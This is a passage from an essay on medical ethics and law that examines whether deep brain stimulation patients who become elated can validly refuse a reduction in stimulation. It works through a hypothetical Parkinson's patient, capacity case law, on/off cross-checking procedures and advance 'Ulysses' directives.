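A hypothetical patient, Helen, is a 66-year-old retired teacher with Parkinson's disease. Three weeks after clinicians raised her stimulator's amplitude, she is sleeping five hours a night, talking quickly and planning to spend a third of her savings on a pottery studio. She has no delusions. Her neurologist proposes lowering the amplitude slightly, and she refuses. She can list the risks accurately and repeat them an hour later. Two assessors who heard her answers could still disagree about whether she has decisional capacity.

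| What Helen says | Reading that supports capacity | Reading that casts doubt on it |
|---|---|---|
| "Some people on a setting like mine lose their savings." | She understands the risk. | She is describing other people and does not apply it to herself. |
| "I was careful for forty years, and I would rather have this." | She has compared the risk with something she values more. | The remark comes from her mood, and she has not compared anything. |
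| Asked what she would do if the money ran out: "It won't." | She is confident, as many people are about their plans. | She cannot consider the bad outcome long enough to weigh it. |

The dispute is about the word "weigh". In the dialysis case, MacDonald distinguished being unable to weigh information from choosing to give it little weight. Someone who can use and weigh a fact may decide to give it no weight. On that reading, Helen's indifference to her savings doesn't show that she lacks capacity. But MacDonald also cited a definition on which weighing involves grasping the different considerations and connecting them with each other. The doubting assessor could reply that Helen can name the considerations without connecting them.

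The psychiatrists in MacDonald's case disagreed in much the same way. The patient, known as C, was a woman of about fifty whose kidneys had failed after an overdose. She had built her life around looks, money and what she called her "sparkly" lifestyle. Her liver consultant gave her kidneys an 85 to 95% chance of recovering if she continued dialysis, but she refused it. One psychiatrist thought rigid, black-and-white thinking kept her from weighing this prognosis. Another thought she could not consider alternative futures or put herself in her daughters' place. A third found that she had capacity. MacDonald criticised his report, partly because it quoted only one remark of hers and did not mention that she had taken an opioid painkiller before making it. MacDonald still concluded, on balance, that she could decide.

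His complaint about the painkiller suggests that a medical influence can matter as evidence, because it may make an assessor less sure what a remark reveals, though the drug alone does not take away the person's right to decide. A careful assessor would likewise record Helen's stimulation settings and when they changed, and would probably ask what might make her reconsider. If she said she would accept a reduction once she began frightening her grandchildren, she would show that she could relate a risk to her choice. If she could not take the question seriously, the assessor would have more reason to doubt her capacity. Even this would not be conclusive, since two psychiatrists thought C could not contemplate recovery and the court still let her decide.

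The cause would also be easier to investigate in Helen's case, because her mood changed soon after a dated adjustment to the stimulator. C's psychiatrists were unsure whether a personality disorder or plain stubbornness lay behind her refusal. But the timing of Helen's mood change would help explain an inability to decide only if an assessor had first found one. If the evidence on whether she could weigh the relevant information remained evenly balanced, she would be presumed to have capacity and her refusal would stand.

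### What researchers have measured

Researchers usually measure decisional capacity with the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a literature review, describes it as a semi-structured interview of 20 to 25 minutes that covers the four abilities in the US standard. A related version measures capacity to consent to research.

Fisher, Dunn and colleagues (2012), in *The ethics of research on deep brain stimulation for depression*, gave the research version to 31 participants in studies of stimulation for severe depression. They performed excellently, but many confused research with treatment, an error known as therapeutic misconception. A high score therefore did not rule out an important misunderstanding. Because these patients were depressed and were deciding about research, their scores don't show whether an elated patient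 can refuse a reduction in stimulation.

In *Are non-demented patients with Parkinson's disease able to decide about their own treatment?*, Eygelshoven, van den Hout and colleagues (2017) asked 46 people with Parkinson's disease and 94 healthy people to consider deep brain stimulation for a fictional patient. The people with Parkinson's disease had higher capacity scores overall and scored higher on understanding. Among them, those who did worse on a test of shifting between concepts tended to have lower capacity scores. *Access to device-aided therapies in advanced Parkinson's disease* notes that the participants with Parkinson's disease were fairly young, averaging 61, and had been ill for only about five years. The study gives some reassurance about the capacity of people considering surgery, but the task did not require anyone to judge a device that was altering their own mood.

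Mandarelli and colleagues reviewed the evidence by condition and found no studies of decision-making capacity in stimulated patients with dystonia, essential tremor or Tourette syndrome, and none of capacity to consent to treatment in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. They described a "significant lack of data" and advised clinicians to watch for hypomania after surgery. More recently, the Mayo Clinic's *Agency In Deep Brain Stimulation Patients* was designed to compare patients' sense of agency before and after implantation for Parkinson's disease. A sense of agency differs from capacity, because a manic patient might feel entirely in charge while being unable to weigh a risk.

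None of these researchers tested whether elated patients had the capacity to refuse a change in settings. We therefore do not know how many such refusals would pass the legal test, or how often two trained assessors would agree about one.

### The man who accepted lithium but not a change to his device

A 2022 teaching case by Heyman-Kantor and Cockerill resembles this problem closely. The invented patient, Mr Johnson, is a 49-year-old advertising executive who was treated for severe depression with a vagus nerve stimulator, an implanted device that sends pulses to a nerve in the neck. His mood improves moderately, but eight months after surgery he is sleeping three or four hours a night without feeling tired. He argues with his wife, paces the halls and plans to leave his firm to become a property developer. A hospital admits him with mania. He says he will take medication but will not allow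 any adjustment to his stimulator.

Heyman-Kantor and Cockerill ask whether the psychiatrist should switch off the device anyway, withhold medication until the patient agrees to have it switched off, or give him medication even if the device stays on. They choose the last option because they think respect for his wishes and the likely benefit of medication outweigh the possible harm of leaving the stimulator running. The patient takes lithium and recovers in three weeks.

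Their answer depends heavily on a few case reports. In one, mania that began six months after implantation resolved with drugs and no change to the device. A second described two patients, one who recovered with drugs alone and one whose doctors also switched off the stimulator. In a third, doctors switched off a patient's device during a manic episode and turned it back on a month after he recovered, and the mania did not return. Since medication alone had worked for some patients, Mr Johnson's doctors could respect his refusal and still treat his mania.

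The case supports the capacity view less than it first appears to. Heyman-Kantor and Cockerill recognise that severe mania can impair capacity, but they do not establish whether Mr Johnson has capacity. If he lacks it, his refusal does not bind his doctors, and his agreement to take lithium is not valid consent either. They might still leave the current unchanged, but their reason would be that this was the best way to care for him. Adjusting the device could also be easier to justify with a subthalamic stimulator, since many patients recovered after clinicians moved the stimulation to another contact. The case gives no reason to think that leaving the current unchanged would still be best if medication failed or the mania became dangerous.

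### When the patient's concerns have changed

Critics of the capacity view doubt that these tests assess the right thing. A patient may understand the information and reason from it without error, yet reach a different answer because stimulation has changed what matters to them. Pugh, Aziz and colleagues (2019), in *Deep brain stimulation and revising the Mental Health Act*, argue that the problem may be the "evaluative weight" a patient gives to the facts. Under the Mental Health Act's rules for psychiatric brain surgery, doctors certify only that the patient can understand the nature, purpose and likely effects of treatment. The Mental Capacity Act also requires the ability to use or weigh information, which Pugh and colleagues consider essential for stimulation because a patient's values may shift over years of treatment.

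That addition helps less than it might seem to. On MacDonald's reading, an assessor checks only whether a person can weigh information, and may not reject how much weight they give each consideration. If stimulation leaves Helen able to compare risks but makes her care much less about money and family peace, she passes. The MacArthur interview is also unlikely to detect the change. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention* criticises it for measuring mainly cognitive and intellectual abilities and leaving out emotion.

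Research on depression shows how much the result of a capacity assessment can depend on which abilities assessors test. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* reports that only 5.4% of depressed inpatients in an early study were impaired in understanding and 7.6% in reasoning. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, a systematic review, gives an overall impairment rate of 23.9% once researchers also tested appreciation, which was impaired in half of the patients with any impairment. Testing appreciation would probably identify impairment in some elated patients too, especially those who deny that a risk applies to them, but it would miss a patient who accepts that she may lose her savings and her marriage and no longer minds.

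Defenders of the capacity view answer that a test strict enough to disqualify her would also disqualify many ordinary patients. People choose treatment while grieving, frightened, in pain or newly in love, and all of these can change what they care about. Many candidates for brain surgery are depressed or take dopamine drugs that can make people impulsive. If a medical influence on a patient's values invalidated a decision, these candidates' consent to the implant would be as doubtful as a later refusal to have it turned down. C would also have failed a test that required sensible values, and MacDonald warned that judging the merits of a refusal risks "penalising individuality".

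This is a good answer to any general test of whether a patient's values are reasonable. It is less persuasive against a narrower test for an abrupt change in values soon after a known change in stimulation. C's daughters recognised her refusal as typical of the woman they had always known, whereas Helen's new priorities began three weeks ago, after an adjustment that clinicians could reverse. An assessor could treat that difference as a reason for doubt without objecting to unusual people in general.

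Even a narrow test would sometimes count against patients whose new preferences were an improvement. The factory supervisor's relief from depression was also abrupt and followed stimulation, but he and his wife both had good reasons to welcome it. When the timing of a change shows that stimulation influenced a preference, it does not show whether the patient would be wrong to keep that preference.

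## The view that the patient should be asked again with the stimulation changed

Nobody can tell from Helen's answers alone whether she is refusing a lower amplitude because the higher one is influencing her. Changing the stimulation and asking her again might show this. Meier and D'Sa have turned this idea into a procedure they call cross-checking. They designed it for any medical decision that a patient with a stimulator faces, including those unrelated to the device. It tests for an on/off discrepancy, which is a difference in the patient's capacity or choice depending on whether the stimulator is on or off.

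### How the cross-check works

If a clinician finds that a patient lacks decisional capacity, Meier and D'Sa want the clinician to switch the device off if it was on, or on if it was off, at least once. They count this among the practicable steps that the Mental Capacity Act requires, even if the chance of restoring capacity is slim. Leentjens's patient was competent only with the current off, and he made his decision in that state.

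If the patient already has capacity, the clinician can only offer the test. A patient who accepts first makes the decision as usual. The clinician then changes the stimulation, waits, and presents the same options again.

Meier and D'Sa set no fixed waiting time, because it depends on the patient and on where the electrodes are, but they expect a few hours at most. The evidence on timing comes mainly from studies of movement. Temperli and colleagues advised waiting at least three hours. In *Reduced pre-movement subthalamic beta desynchronization marks motor deficit in Parkinson's disease*, researchers waited only 15 to 75 minutes, depending on the task. In *Association of deep brain stimulation washout effects with Parkinson disease duration*, researchers measured finger tapping every two minutes and saw a quick partial loss of benefit, then a slower decline.

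Mood can change much faster. Simmons and Dashtipour (2015), in *The Quantitative Measurement of Reversible Acute Depression after Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation*, describe a man who became depressed within 90 seconds of one kind of stimulation and recovered as soon as they changed the setting. Mood can also change much more slowly, as it did in the factory supervisor whose mania lasted six weeks after the stimulator was switched off. A clinician therefore has to check whether the patient's mood has changed before asking the second time, because the return of a tremor doesn't show that it has.

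One method Meier and D'Sa suggest for resolving a disagreement between the patient's two answers requires a word-for-word record of the patient's reasons. The clinician cannot know in advance whether the answers will differ, so it makes sense to record the reasons every time.

If the answers agree, the procedure ends. Meier and D'Sa write in their German summary that matching preferences can count as uninfluenced by the stimulation. That claim is too strong. The supervisor, for example, would have been manic both times. Patients may also want to be consistent with what they remember saying a few hours earlier. Agreement is better evidence when the patient's mood has clearly returned to normal between the two interviews.

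### Five ways to handle two different answers

Some patients will have capacity in both states and still choose differently. Meier and D'Sa offer five ways to proceed.

One option is to follow the answer the patient gives in their usual state, which for most people with Parkinson's disease is with the stimulator on. They have thought about their options in that state and will probably live with the result in it, so they are more likely to go on accepting the decision. But if the disease or a side effect later forces a change in stimulation, their preferences may change too.

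One option is to follow the patient's latest answer. This fits English law, under which an earlier decision cannot bind a patient who has capacity, and it resembles ordinary practice. It also gives the patient the most time to reflect and gather information. But the patient may have given that answer after only an afternoon on a new setting, and the rule works badly for anyone whose settings change often.

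Another rule would be to follow the patient's earliest answer, which would require a change in the law. The result will often match that of the usual-state rule, because patients normally come to a first consultation in their usual state. However, they have had the least time to think by then, and the date of that consultation has nothing to do with their stimulation. The rule would also stop a clinician from repeatedly changing the settings to get the answer they want, an advantage that Meier and D'Sa do not mention.

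One way to ask again is to confront the patient with their own reasons. The clinician records the patient's choice and reasons in one state, then asks for a new decision and reasons in the other. The patient hears the first set of reasons only after giving the second, and then says whether the first set changes their mind. Meier and D'Sa expect this to give the most detailed picture, but it takes a lot of staff time. Patients often cannot separate the effect of the current from their own reasoning, because the two combine into one plausible explanation. To treat both states equally, the clinician would also have to return the stimulator to its original setting and let the patient hear the second set of reasons there. If the patient's answers still differ between the two states, the method offers no further help.

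One approach is for the clinician to change the treatment plans on offer until the patient makes the same choice under both stimulation settings. A consistent choice is desirable, but another plan is not always available, and a clinician who keeps removing options may leave the patient agreeing to the only one left.

Suppose Helen agrees to a cross-check. She has had her stimulator for four years, and her clinicians raised the amplitude three weeks ago. At ten in the morning, with the stimulator on, she refuses a reduction because she has not felt so well in years. Her neurologist then switches the stimulator off. By one o'clock she is stiff and trembling, and says she has been frightening her daughter and wants the amplitude lowered. She passes the legal test for capacity both times.

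| Rule | Result for Helen | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Usual state | She keeps the higher amplitude. | Her neurologist could count the amplitude she had for four years as her usual state, but nobody has asked her at that amplitude. |
| Latest answer | The neurologist lowers the amplitude. | The neurologist could switch the stimulator back on and ask a third time. |
| Earliest answer | She keeps the higher amplitude. | The neurologist could have held the first interview with the stimulator off. |
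| Her own reasons | There is no result unless one set of reasons persuades her in both states. | She might give more weight to her daughter's fear on hearing her own words. |
| New options | She accepts some other change in both states, such as moving the current to a higher contact. | There may be no setting that controls her movement without lifting her mood. |

The same two answers can therefore justify keeping the amplitude, lowering it or doing something else. The result also depends on the neurologist's choices, such as the order of the interviews and when to stop asking. That is a problem because the neurologist proposed the reduction. A neurologist who wanted the reduction could ask first with the stimulator on, then with it off, and follow the latest answer. Fixing the order of the interviews and the rule for which answer to follow before the first interview would prevent this.

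Setting the order of the interviews in advance would not stop it from influencing the answers. In *Reappearance of Symptoms after GPi‐DBS Discontinuation in Cervical Dystonia*, a study of a disorder that twists the neck, researchers examined eight patients first with stimulation on and four first with it off, to control for order. Helen's interviews can't be balanced this way because she is one person and can have only one first interview.

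Meier and D'Sa do not say which rule is best, because they prefer not to take sides in philosophical disputes about the self and about what makes a preference authentic. They think it more urgent that clinics start cross-checking at all. A cross-check could alert the neurologist to an influence that nobody had noticed. But the neurologist still has to leave Helen's stimulator at some amplitude that afternoon, and the procedure does not determine which amplitude that should be.

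### Whether patients judge better with the stimulator off

Meier and D'Sa reject the view that the answer Helen gives with the stimulator off is her own and the other is a product of the current. They give the example of an invented patient, Margaret, who decides better with her stimulator on. They also argue that an implant can become part of a person's identity over time, so a patient's authentic preferences may sometimes be those expressed under stimulation.

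Switching the stimulator off can also leave patients in a poor condition to decide. Stoehr, Pazira and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Brain Stimulation in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease*, interviewed ten men who had joined a trial about eleven years earlier. The trial required repeated weeks without medication and, for those with a stimulator, without stimulation. Participants completed all of these weeks during the first two years, but when they tried again at year eleven, six of the nine interviewed stopped early, and several found it emotionally difficult. A cross-check lasts hours and need not interrupt medication, so it should be much easier to bear. Even so, patients with advanced disease may answer the second time mainly because they want the stimulation back.

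*Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes*, a German neurology guideline, describes a rarer danger, a potentially life-threatening reaction with severe immobility and fever. It can begin within hours to days of a stimulator failing in someone who has relied on it for years. The evidence is a few case reports and case series. *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease Patients* includes an altered mental state in its definition of the syndrome, and that would make a second answer useless. A few supervised hours without stimulation are presumably safer than an unplanned failure, since staff can restore the current. In the dystonia study, they did so within ten minutes when one patient suddenly got worse.

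According to *Risk‐Benefit Considerations in Deep Brain Stimulation Discontinuation for Late‐Stage Parkinson's Disease*, about 20% of late-stage patients get only limited benefit from stimulation. These patients would lose little movement if they were asked again with the stimulator off, and their answers would be easier to trust.

Years of stimulation can also have effects that continue after it stops. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, cites research on people who had received stimulation for movement disorders for more than four and a half years and kept some of the benefit after it ended, possibly because their brains had reorganised. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, an interview study of 18 patients, reports that some patients whom stimulation had not helped felt worse after it was switched off than they had before treatment,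 and that this did not seem to pass.

Stopping stimulation has effects of its own. *Deep brain stimulation of the internal capsule enhances human cognitive control* reports retesting people after at least an hour without stimulation. The researchers expected a rebound, in which the brain reacts to losing the current, and noted that it lasts well beyond an hour. An answer a patient gives during a rebound reflects that reaction as well as the absence of stimulation.

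A patient's answers can differ even between two periods with the stimulator off. Simmons and Dashtipour gave their patient the same depression questionnaire three times (higher scores mean worse depression). He scored 15 with the stimulation off, 19 with it on and 6 with it off again. Relief at feeling better may explain the last score, and this was only one patient. But a clinician who had taken just one "off" reading could have concluded that the stimulation had a small effect or a large one, depending on which reading it was.

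Switching the stimulator back on also complicates matters, because a third interview soon afterward could catch a patient in a better mood than they usually have with it on. *Rapid effects of deep brain stimulation reactivation on symptoms and neuroendocrine parameters* (de Koning, Figee and colleagues, 2016) describes a study of 15 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose stimulators had been off for a week. On average, the patients rated their depression 48% lower half an hour after reactivation and 69% lower after six hours. They knew that the current was on, so expectation may account for part of the improvement. Such a lift in mood is often temporary, and one participant switched the stimulator off every evening and on every morning to get it again.

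Medication can also affect a patient's decisions. Pagnier, Asaad and Frank (2024) found that dopamine drugs made people with Parkinson's disease more sensitive to benefits relative to costs, while stimulation made their decisions fast but inconsistent. If Helen's neurologist switches off the current but keeps her on her drugs, they can still influence her answer. Stopping the drugs too will leave Helen less able to move.

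So no device state is neutral. Meier and D'Sa considered whether the clinician could instead judge neutrally which answer better fits the patient's life story. They doubted that most clinicians know their patients well enough. A relative might, but involving one requires the patient's consent and brings in the relative's own wishes. The factory supervisor's wife, for example, knew him very well, and she also wanted the stimulation left alone.

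Some states are still better for deciding than others. A man with delusions about his doctors is worse placed to judge their advice than a man with a tremor, because he is less able to reason about the choice. An assessor can examine that ability directly.

Pugh gives a reason for trying both states that holds even if neither is neutral. He calls an effect reversible in a "full-blooded" sense if someone can start and stop it at will, unlike a cold, which is merely temporary. Some treatments produce what the philosopher Laurie Paul calls a transformative experience, which changes a person fundamentally and is so new that they cannot know beforehand what it will be like. A patient who can turn such an effect on and off can find out what it is like without committing to it permanently. Leentjens's patient had experienced both mania and immobility when he chose between them.

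That argument is strongest for a patient who has known only one of the two states. Helen lived with the lower amplitude for four years, so she knows what it is like. Her difficulty may be that those years now seem dull to her, whereas the past three weeks seem alarming when the stimulator is off. Meier and D'Sa point out that switching the device can change how a patient feels about the same memory.

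### When the choice is about the stimulator itself

Meier and D'Sa imagine Ruth, a cancer patient with a stimulator who is choosing between two operations. Her surgeons can switch the stimulator off and on again without changing either operation. Helen's decision is about the stimulator itself, so testing her the same way imposes a more extreme version of the change she has refused.

Asking Helen with the stimulator off also makes the wrong comparison. She has to choose between her present amplitude and a slightly lower one, and she would be less stiff at either than with no current at all. Her discomfort with the stimulator off could push her answer either way. She might accept the reduction because her mood has settled, or refuse it because she now dreads losing any stimulation. Asking her at the proposed amplitude, or with a different contact active, would be more informative. But to ask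 her at the lower amplitude, the neurologist would have to carry out the reduction, at least for a few hours.

The usual-state rule also loses much of its appeal. Meier and D'Sa prefer that patients decide in the state in which they will live with the result. Ruth will be in the same state whichever operation she picks, but Helen's state depends on the decision itself. If she keeps the higher amplitude, she will probably go on approving of it. If the neurologist lowers it and her mood settles, she may well approve of that instead, so her later satisfaction would not show that either decision had been right. In an extreme case, such as that of Leentjens's patient, the decision also removes the patient's capacity to reconsider it.

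Redesigning the options works better here than the other methods. Meier and D'Sa meant clinicians to change the treatment plans and leave the stimulation settings alone, but when the dispute is about the stimulator, the settings are the treatment plans. Clinicians can often try several settings, and Lellis and colleagues add that a mood stabiliser may allow a patient to keep an electrode position that helps movement. *Anatomical Correlates of Uncontrollable Laughter With Unilateral Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a 39-year-old woman who laughed uncontrollably whenever clinicians activated the lowest contact on her left lead at 2 volts. Other contacts improved her movement without affecting her mood. A year later, with two of those contacts in use, her movement score without medication had improved from 51 to 26 points.

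That woman was not refusing anything, but a similar change might satisfy Helen in both states. A two-week reduction might too, with a fixed date on which she could ask for the old amplitude back. If an acceptable setting can be found, her neurologist would not have to decide which of her two answers to believe.

### Psychiatric patients and patients who refuse the test

Meier and D'Sa consider their method less suitable for people who have a stimulator to treat a psychiatric disorder. Switching it off could cause them extreme distress or make them a danger to themselves or others, and the clinician has to weigh that risk against the benefit of a better-informed decision. In the study by de Koning and colleagues, patients' average depression and anxiety scores both rose from mild to severe after a week without stimulation. A shorter test may be tolerable, since nobody in the internal capsule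 study suffered adverse psychological consequences from the session with stimulation off. But an hour may be too short to show how the person would decide without stimulation, because relapse can take a week.

Any patient with capacity may also refuse the test, and Meier and D'Sa say that refusing must not take away the patient's right to decide about treatment. If Ruth refuses, she still has an ordinary decision to make about surgery, though some doubt remains. But Helen's refusal would bring back the original problem, because the elation that may be making her refuse a lower amplitude gives her the same reason to refuse a few hours without stimulation.

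The patient's neurologist could switch the stimulator off without her agreement only after establishing that she lacks capacity, which is the point in doubt. So unless she consents, she can't be asked again with the stimulator off, even though a second answer would be most useful in a case like hers.

Meier and D'Sa want doctors to tell patients before implantation that stimulation may influence their later decisions, and to tell them again whenever asking for their consent to something else. A patient who heard this before surgery could agree in advance to a cross-check if she ever became elated. But if she still had capacity when she became elated, she could change her mind and refuse under English law.

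## The view that instructions given in advance should prevail

Suppose that in her second year with the stimulator, before she became elated, Helen had signed a paper telling her neurologist to turn the current down if she ever became elated and reckless, and to ignore any objection she made at the time. Such a paper is a Ulysses contract, an advance instruction that asks others to override the signer's later refusal. The name comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them not to release him even if he begged.

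Ordinary advance directives do less than this. In *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, Tania Gergel and Gareth Owen describe three common kinds, which let people refuse a treatment, record wishes that doctors need not follow, or name someone to decide for them. Legislators wrote the laws mainly for dying patients and people with dementia or brain injuries, who rarely go back and forth between having capacity and lacking it. In *Ulysses Arrangements in Psychiatric Treatment*, Bielby (2014) quotes another writer's view that someone who signs a Ulysses contract "seeks protection from psychosis", whereas the maker of a "psychiatric will" "seeks protection from psychiatry".

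Writers disagree about when a Ulysses contract should take effect. According to *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, most proposals would enforce the contract even when the patient probably still has decisional capacity. Gergel and Owen would enforce it only after the patient has lost that capacity, which is much easier to defend.

### Binding a later self who lacks capacity

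Gergel and Owen centre their argument on P, a 48-year-old former electrician with bipolar disorder who has been in hospital about twenty times. During one manic episode he lost everything in his flat, including the bed. His family notice the early signs and often tell his doctors, but at that stage P refuses treatment and seems in control, so he usually falls below the threshold for compulsory treatment. By the time doctors detain him, much of the damage has happened. For three years, when he is well, he has asked them to detain him as soon as an episode begins. He hates detention but thinks it is the better option.

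Gergel and Owen propose that a clinician first check that P has capacity, is acting freely and is asking for treatment that makes sense given his history. P would then list his warning signs, which include fast speech, irritability, "bible-bashing" and talking about philosophical questions. When the signs appeared, his team would offer treatment. If he refused, they would assess his capacity immediately, using the list as evidence, and could treat him by force only if they found he lacked it. He could change or cancel the document whenever he had capacity.

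The list matters because a manic person can sound reasonable. An assessor who meets P for an hour may hear coherent answers without realizing how unlike him they are. With P's own description, the assessor can compare his present values with those he has held for years. The view's moral justification is what the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called precedent autonomy, the idea that what people want while they can decide for themselves takes priority over what they want when they cannot.

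The same feature creates a risk, and Gergel and Owen accept that their directive would lower the point at which doctors consider coercion. An assessor who relied too heavily on the list might find that P lacked capacity because he had booked a trip. The assessor would then be testing only whether P was behaving as P had predicted. Gergel and Owen make a similar complaint about a Dutch directive that allowed six weeks of compulsory treatment for a woman with bipolar disorder if she showed two of eight signs, which included buying presents and inviting people to dinner. The Dutch rules did not seem to require anyone to assess her capacity at that point.

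### Binding a later self who still has capacity

Assessors could reasonably conclude that Helen has capacity, in which case precedent autonomy offers no reason to override her. Davis (2008) offers a different reason in *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract When Ulysses is Competent to Refuse*. Davis argues that because people live with the consequences of treatment over time, doctors respect their autonomy by helping them shape their circumstances over time, not by giving them whatever they want at this moment or obeying a past wish merely because it came first. A directive helps patients shape their circumstances, so a doctor who enforces one can be respecting the patient's autonomy even while overriding a competent refusal.

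On Gergel and Owen's reading, Davis's argument assumes that the wishes a person has when well are the dominant ones across their life. That is plausible for P, whose episodes last a few months. But a stimulator may keep someone elated for as long as its setting stays the same. Helen's new wishes may become dominant if nobody turns her current down, but her old ones probably will if the neurologist does. Davis's argument therefore gives clearer guidance when elation is likely to grow into a mania whose consequences she would regret on either setting.

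In *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, Standing and Lawlor (2019) focus on a stage they call spiralling, when early symptoms have returned but the person has not yet relapsed. Prompt treatment may still prevent the relapse, but many people at this stage pass a capacity test and so can refuse treatment. One example is Lucy, a professor of microbiology with schizophrenia, who stops her medication because she has been well for so long. She then grows distrustful, ends up living on the streets and recovers only after an arrest. Standing and Lawlor would let doctors enforce Lucy's Ulysses contract while she was spiralling, even if she still had capacity. They offer four arguments for this, to be weighed together.

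The argument begins with the claim that capacity comes in degrees. A spiralling patient may pass the usual test and still be less able to decide than when she signed the contract. Doctors could give more weight to the more capable decision, or require a higher standard of capacity from someone who wants to break a contract. Neither approach fits English law well. Bielby notes that a varying standard would be problematic wherever a statute sets a single test, as the Mental Capacity Act does.

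Standing and Lawlor also think doctors should ask which decision better fits what the patient finds meaningful. They take this question from the surgeon Atul Gawande, who argues that doctors treating dying people often try to prolong life in ways that sacrifice what those people value most. The question is useful for Lucy, whose relapses interrupt a successful career, but less useful for the factory supervisor in Brisbane before he became manic. At that point he was spending his days fishing and seeing friends, and he could have said that stimulation had given him back what mattered.

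Their argument about paternalism starts with a man walking onto a damaged bridge. A passer-by who cannot warn him may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does and still wants to cross, the passer-by should let him. Similarly, doctors could briefly treat a deteriorating patient, wait until she is stable and then let her keep, change or cancel the contract. The comparison is imperfect because Helen already knows the risks, but her neurologist cannot tell whether she has changed her mind or is becoming ill. A fortnight at a lower amplitude would also restrict her much less than a fortnight on a locked ward.

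The last argument addresses the worry that forcing treatment on someone is worse than failing to help. Standing and Lawlor agree that doing harm is generally worse than allowing it, but a father who lets his baby starve acts as badly as one who smothers her. They argue that a doctor with a duty of care who ignores a contract written for exactly this situation may wrong the patient as seriously as one who harms her directly. They admit that this argument alone leads to a stalemate, since treating her by force may be equally bad. The argument is somewhat stronger for a stimulator. Lucy's illness returns by itself, whereas a clinician chose the amplitude that seems to be making Helen elated, so leaving it unchanged is more than failing to help.

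### The law, and what happens in practice

Dutch law has gone unusually far in letting people bind themselves. From 2008 it allowed doctors to treat someone based on a self-binding directive. According to Gergel and Owen, organisations of psychiatric patients had asked for this because reforms in 1994 had tied compulsory treatment to immediate risk, and they wanted to get help sooner. *Ulysses contracts in psychiatry*, a Dutch article, describes contracts that would apply even when a person did not meet the legal test of dangerousness. Few people used the 2008 law, partly because its safeguards made a directive slow and complicated to write and enforce. Another act replaced it in 2020 and kept the self-binding declaration.

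About half of American states had laws on mental health directives by 2008, but these generally let patients change their minds. Two researchers whom Bielby cites say a person with capacity can always revoke a directive. Arizona and Washington let patients choose in advance whether they can also revoke it after losing capacity. Gergel and Owen think Washington's test of capacity suits mania badly because it focuses on cognitive ability, which many people keep while manic.

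In England and Wales, an advance decision can only refuse treatment, and it does not apply while the person has capacity. Bielby quotes a 2003 judgment that any condition making an advance directive irrevocable is "contrary to public policy and void". He infers that a contract binding someone who still has capacity would be unlawful, although the law might accept one that restricted later choices but could still be revoked in some way. The Mental Health Act 2025 strengthens the legal status of advance choice documents, in which people with capacity record their wishes about psychiatric care, but it does not let them give up the right to change their minds.

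The limit to refusals may matter less for patients with a stimulator than for P, who is asking for treatment. Helen could write that she refuses stimulation above a certain amplitude if she ever lacks capacity to consent to it. The Mental Capacity Act lets people refuse to have a treatment continued as well as started, so this wording might bind her doctors. This seems untested in court, and the refusal would have no force if she still had capacity.

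Many people with these illnesses like the idea of binding themselves. In a British survey that Gergel and colleagues published in 2021, 82% of 565 people with bipolar disorder supported self-binding directives. The respondents chose to take part, so the true share may be lower. An earlier survey by the charity SANE, which Standing and Lawlor cite, helps to explain the support. Among 108 people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia, nearly seven in ten had relapsed, and 93% of those worried about relapsing again.

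Clinicians' time may be a bigger obstacle. In a small study, only 2 of 17 Dutch psychiatrists were absolutely opposed to self-binding, but Gergel and Owen also describe a trial of crisis plans for people with psychosis in which many teams set aside no time to work on the plans. A directive for P would need a doctor who knew his history and could see him while he was well, but services often offer patients little contact at those times.

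Tinland and colleagues (2022) tested a less coercive kind of directive in a French trial of 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, all of whom had been hospitalized involuntarily in the previous year. People randomly assigned to one group could prepare a directive with a peer worker, someone who had personal experience of mental illness. The others received information about directives and could write one without that help. Over the next twelve months, 27% of the first group and 40% of the second were compulsorily admitted again. Talking to a peer worker may have helped regardless of what the document contained. The trial also did not test whether doctors should enforce a directive against its author, as P wants.

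### From psychiatry to brain stimulators

Unterrainer and Oduncu suggested in 2015 that doctors use Ulysses contracts as a precaution when treating patients with deep brain stimulation. *Valerie Racine's Commentary on "Deep Brain Stimulation Studies"* notes that doctors would still have difficulty predicting which patients will lose their autonomy, and that someone would still have to decide whether and when to stop the stimulation.

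Clinics could use advance directives without predicting which patients will need them. Prange and colleagues found no risk factors before surgery that identified the 16% of their patients who became manic, so a clinic would have to offer a directive to everyone. Most patients would never need it, but writing one would take little effort, and discussing it might prepare families better than the hour-long education session that left most of the Brisbane couples feeling unprepared.

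No published report seems to describe a clinic that uses Ulysses contracts for stimulator settings. The nearest example is the Dutch patient who chose to be manic and able to move rather than clear-headed and immobile. *Ethical Considerations* (Horstkötter and de Wert, 2020) reports that his doctors arranged to switch the stimulator off periodically so that he would regain capacity and could reconsider. He had committed himself to mania, with regular chances to withdraw, whereas a typical Ulysses contract would protect him from it.

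A contract is in some ways easier to carry out with a stimulator, because the neurologist knows the date of every adjustment, can undo one in minutes and need not detain anyone. But P's directive is based on about twenty previous admissions, and Standing and Lawlor would let people sign only after earlier relapses and only for a treatment that had already worked for them. A Parkinson's patient awaiting surgery has never had an episode caused by stimulation. Turning the current down may also take away some of the patient's ability to move, a harm that P does not face.

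### A directive for Helen

Suppose Helen had a short elated spell in her first year with the stimulator, recovered when her clinicians changed the settings, and wrote a directive some months later. The limits in the directive are only examples.

| Part of the directive | What Helen writes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signs | "Any two of these within two months of a change to my settings: under six hours' sleep for four nights running, much faster speech than usual, dangerous driving, or spending over £2,000 without telling my daughter." | Other people can observe them, and the time limit links them to the stimulator. |
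| Confirmation | "My daughter or my nurse reports the signs. A psychiatrist who did not program my stimulator examines me and confirms them." | Neither an anxious relative nor the neurologist who wants the change can act alone. |
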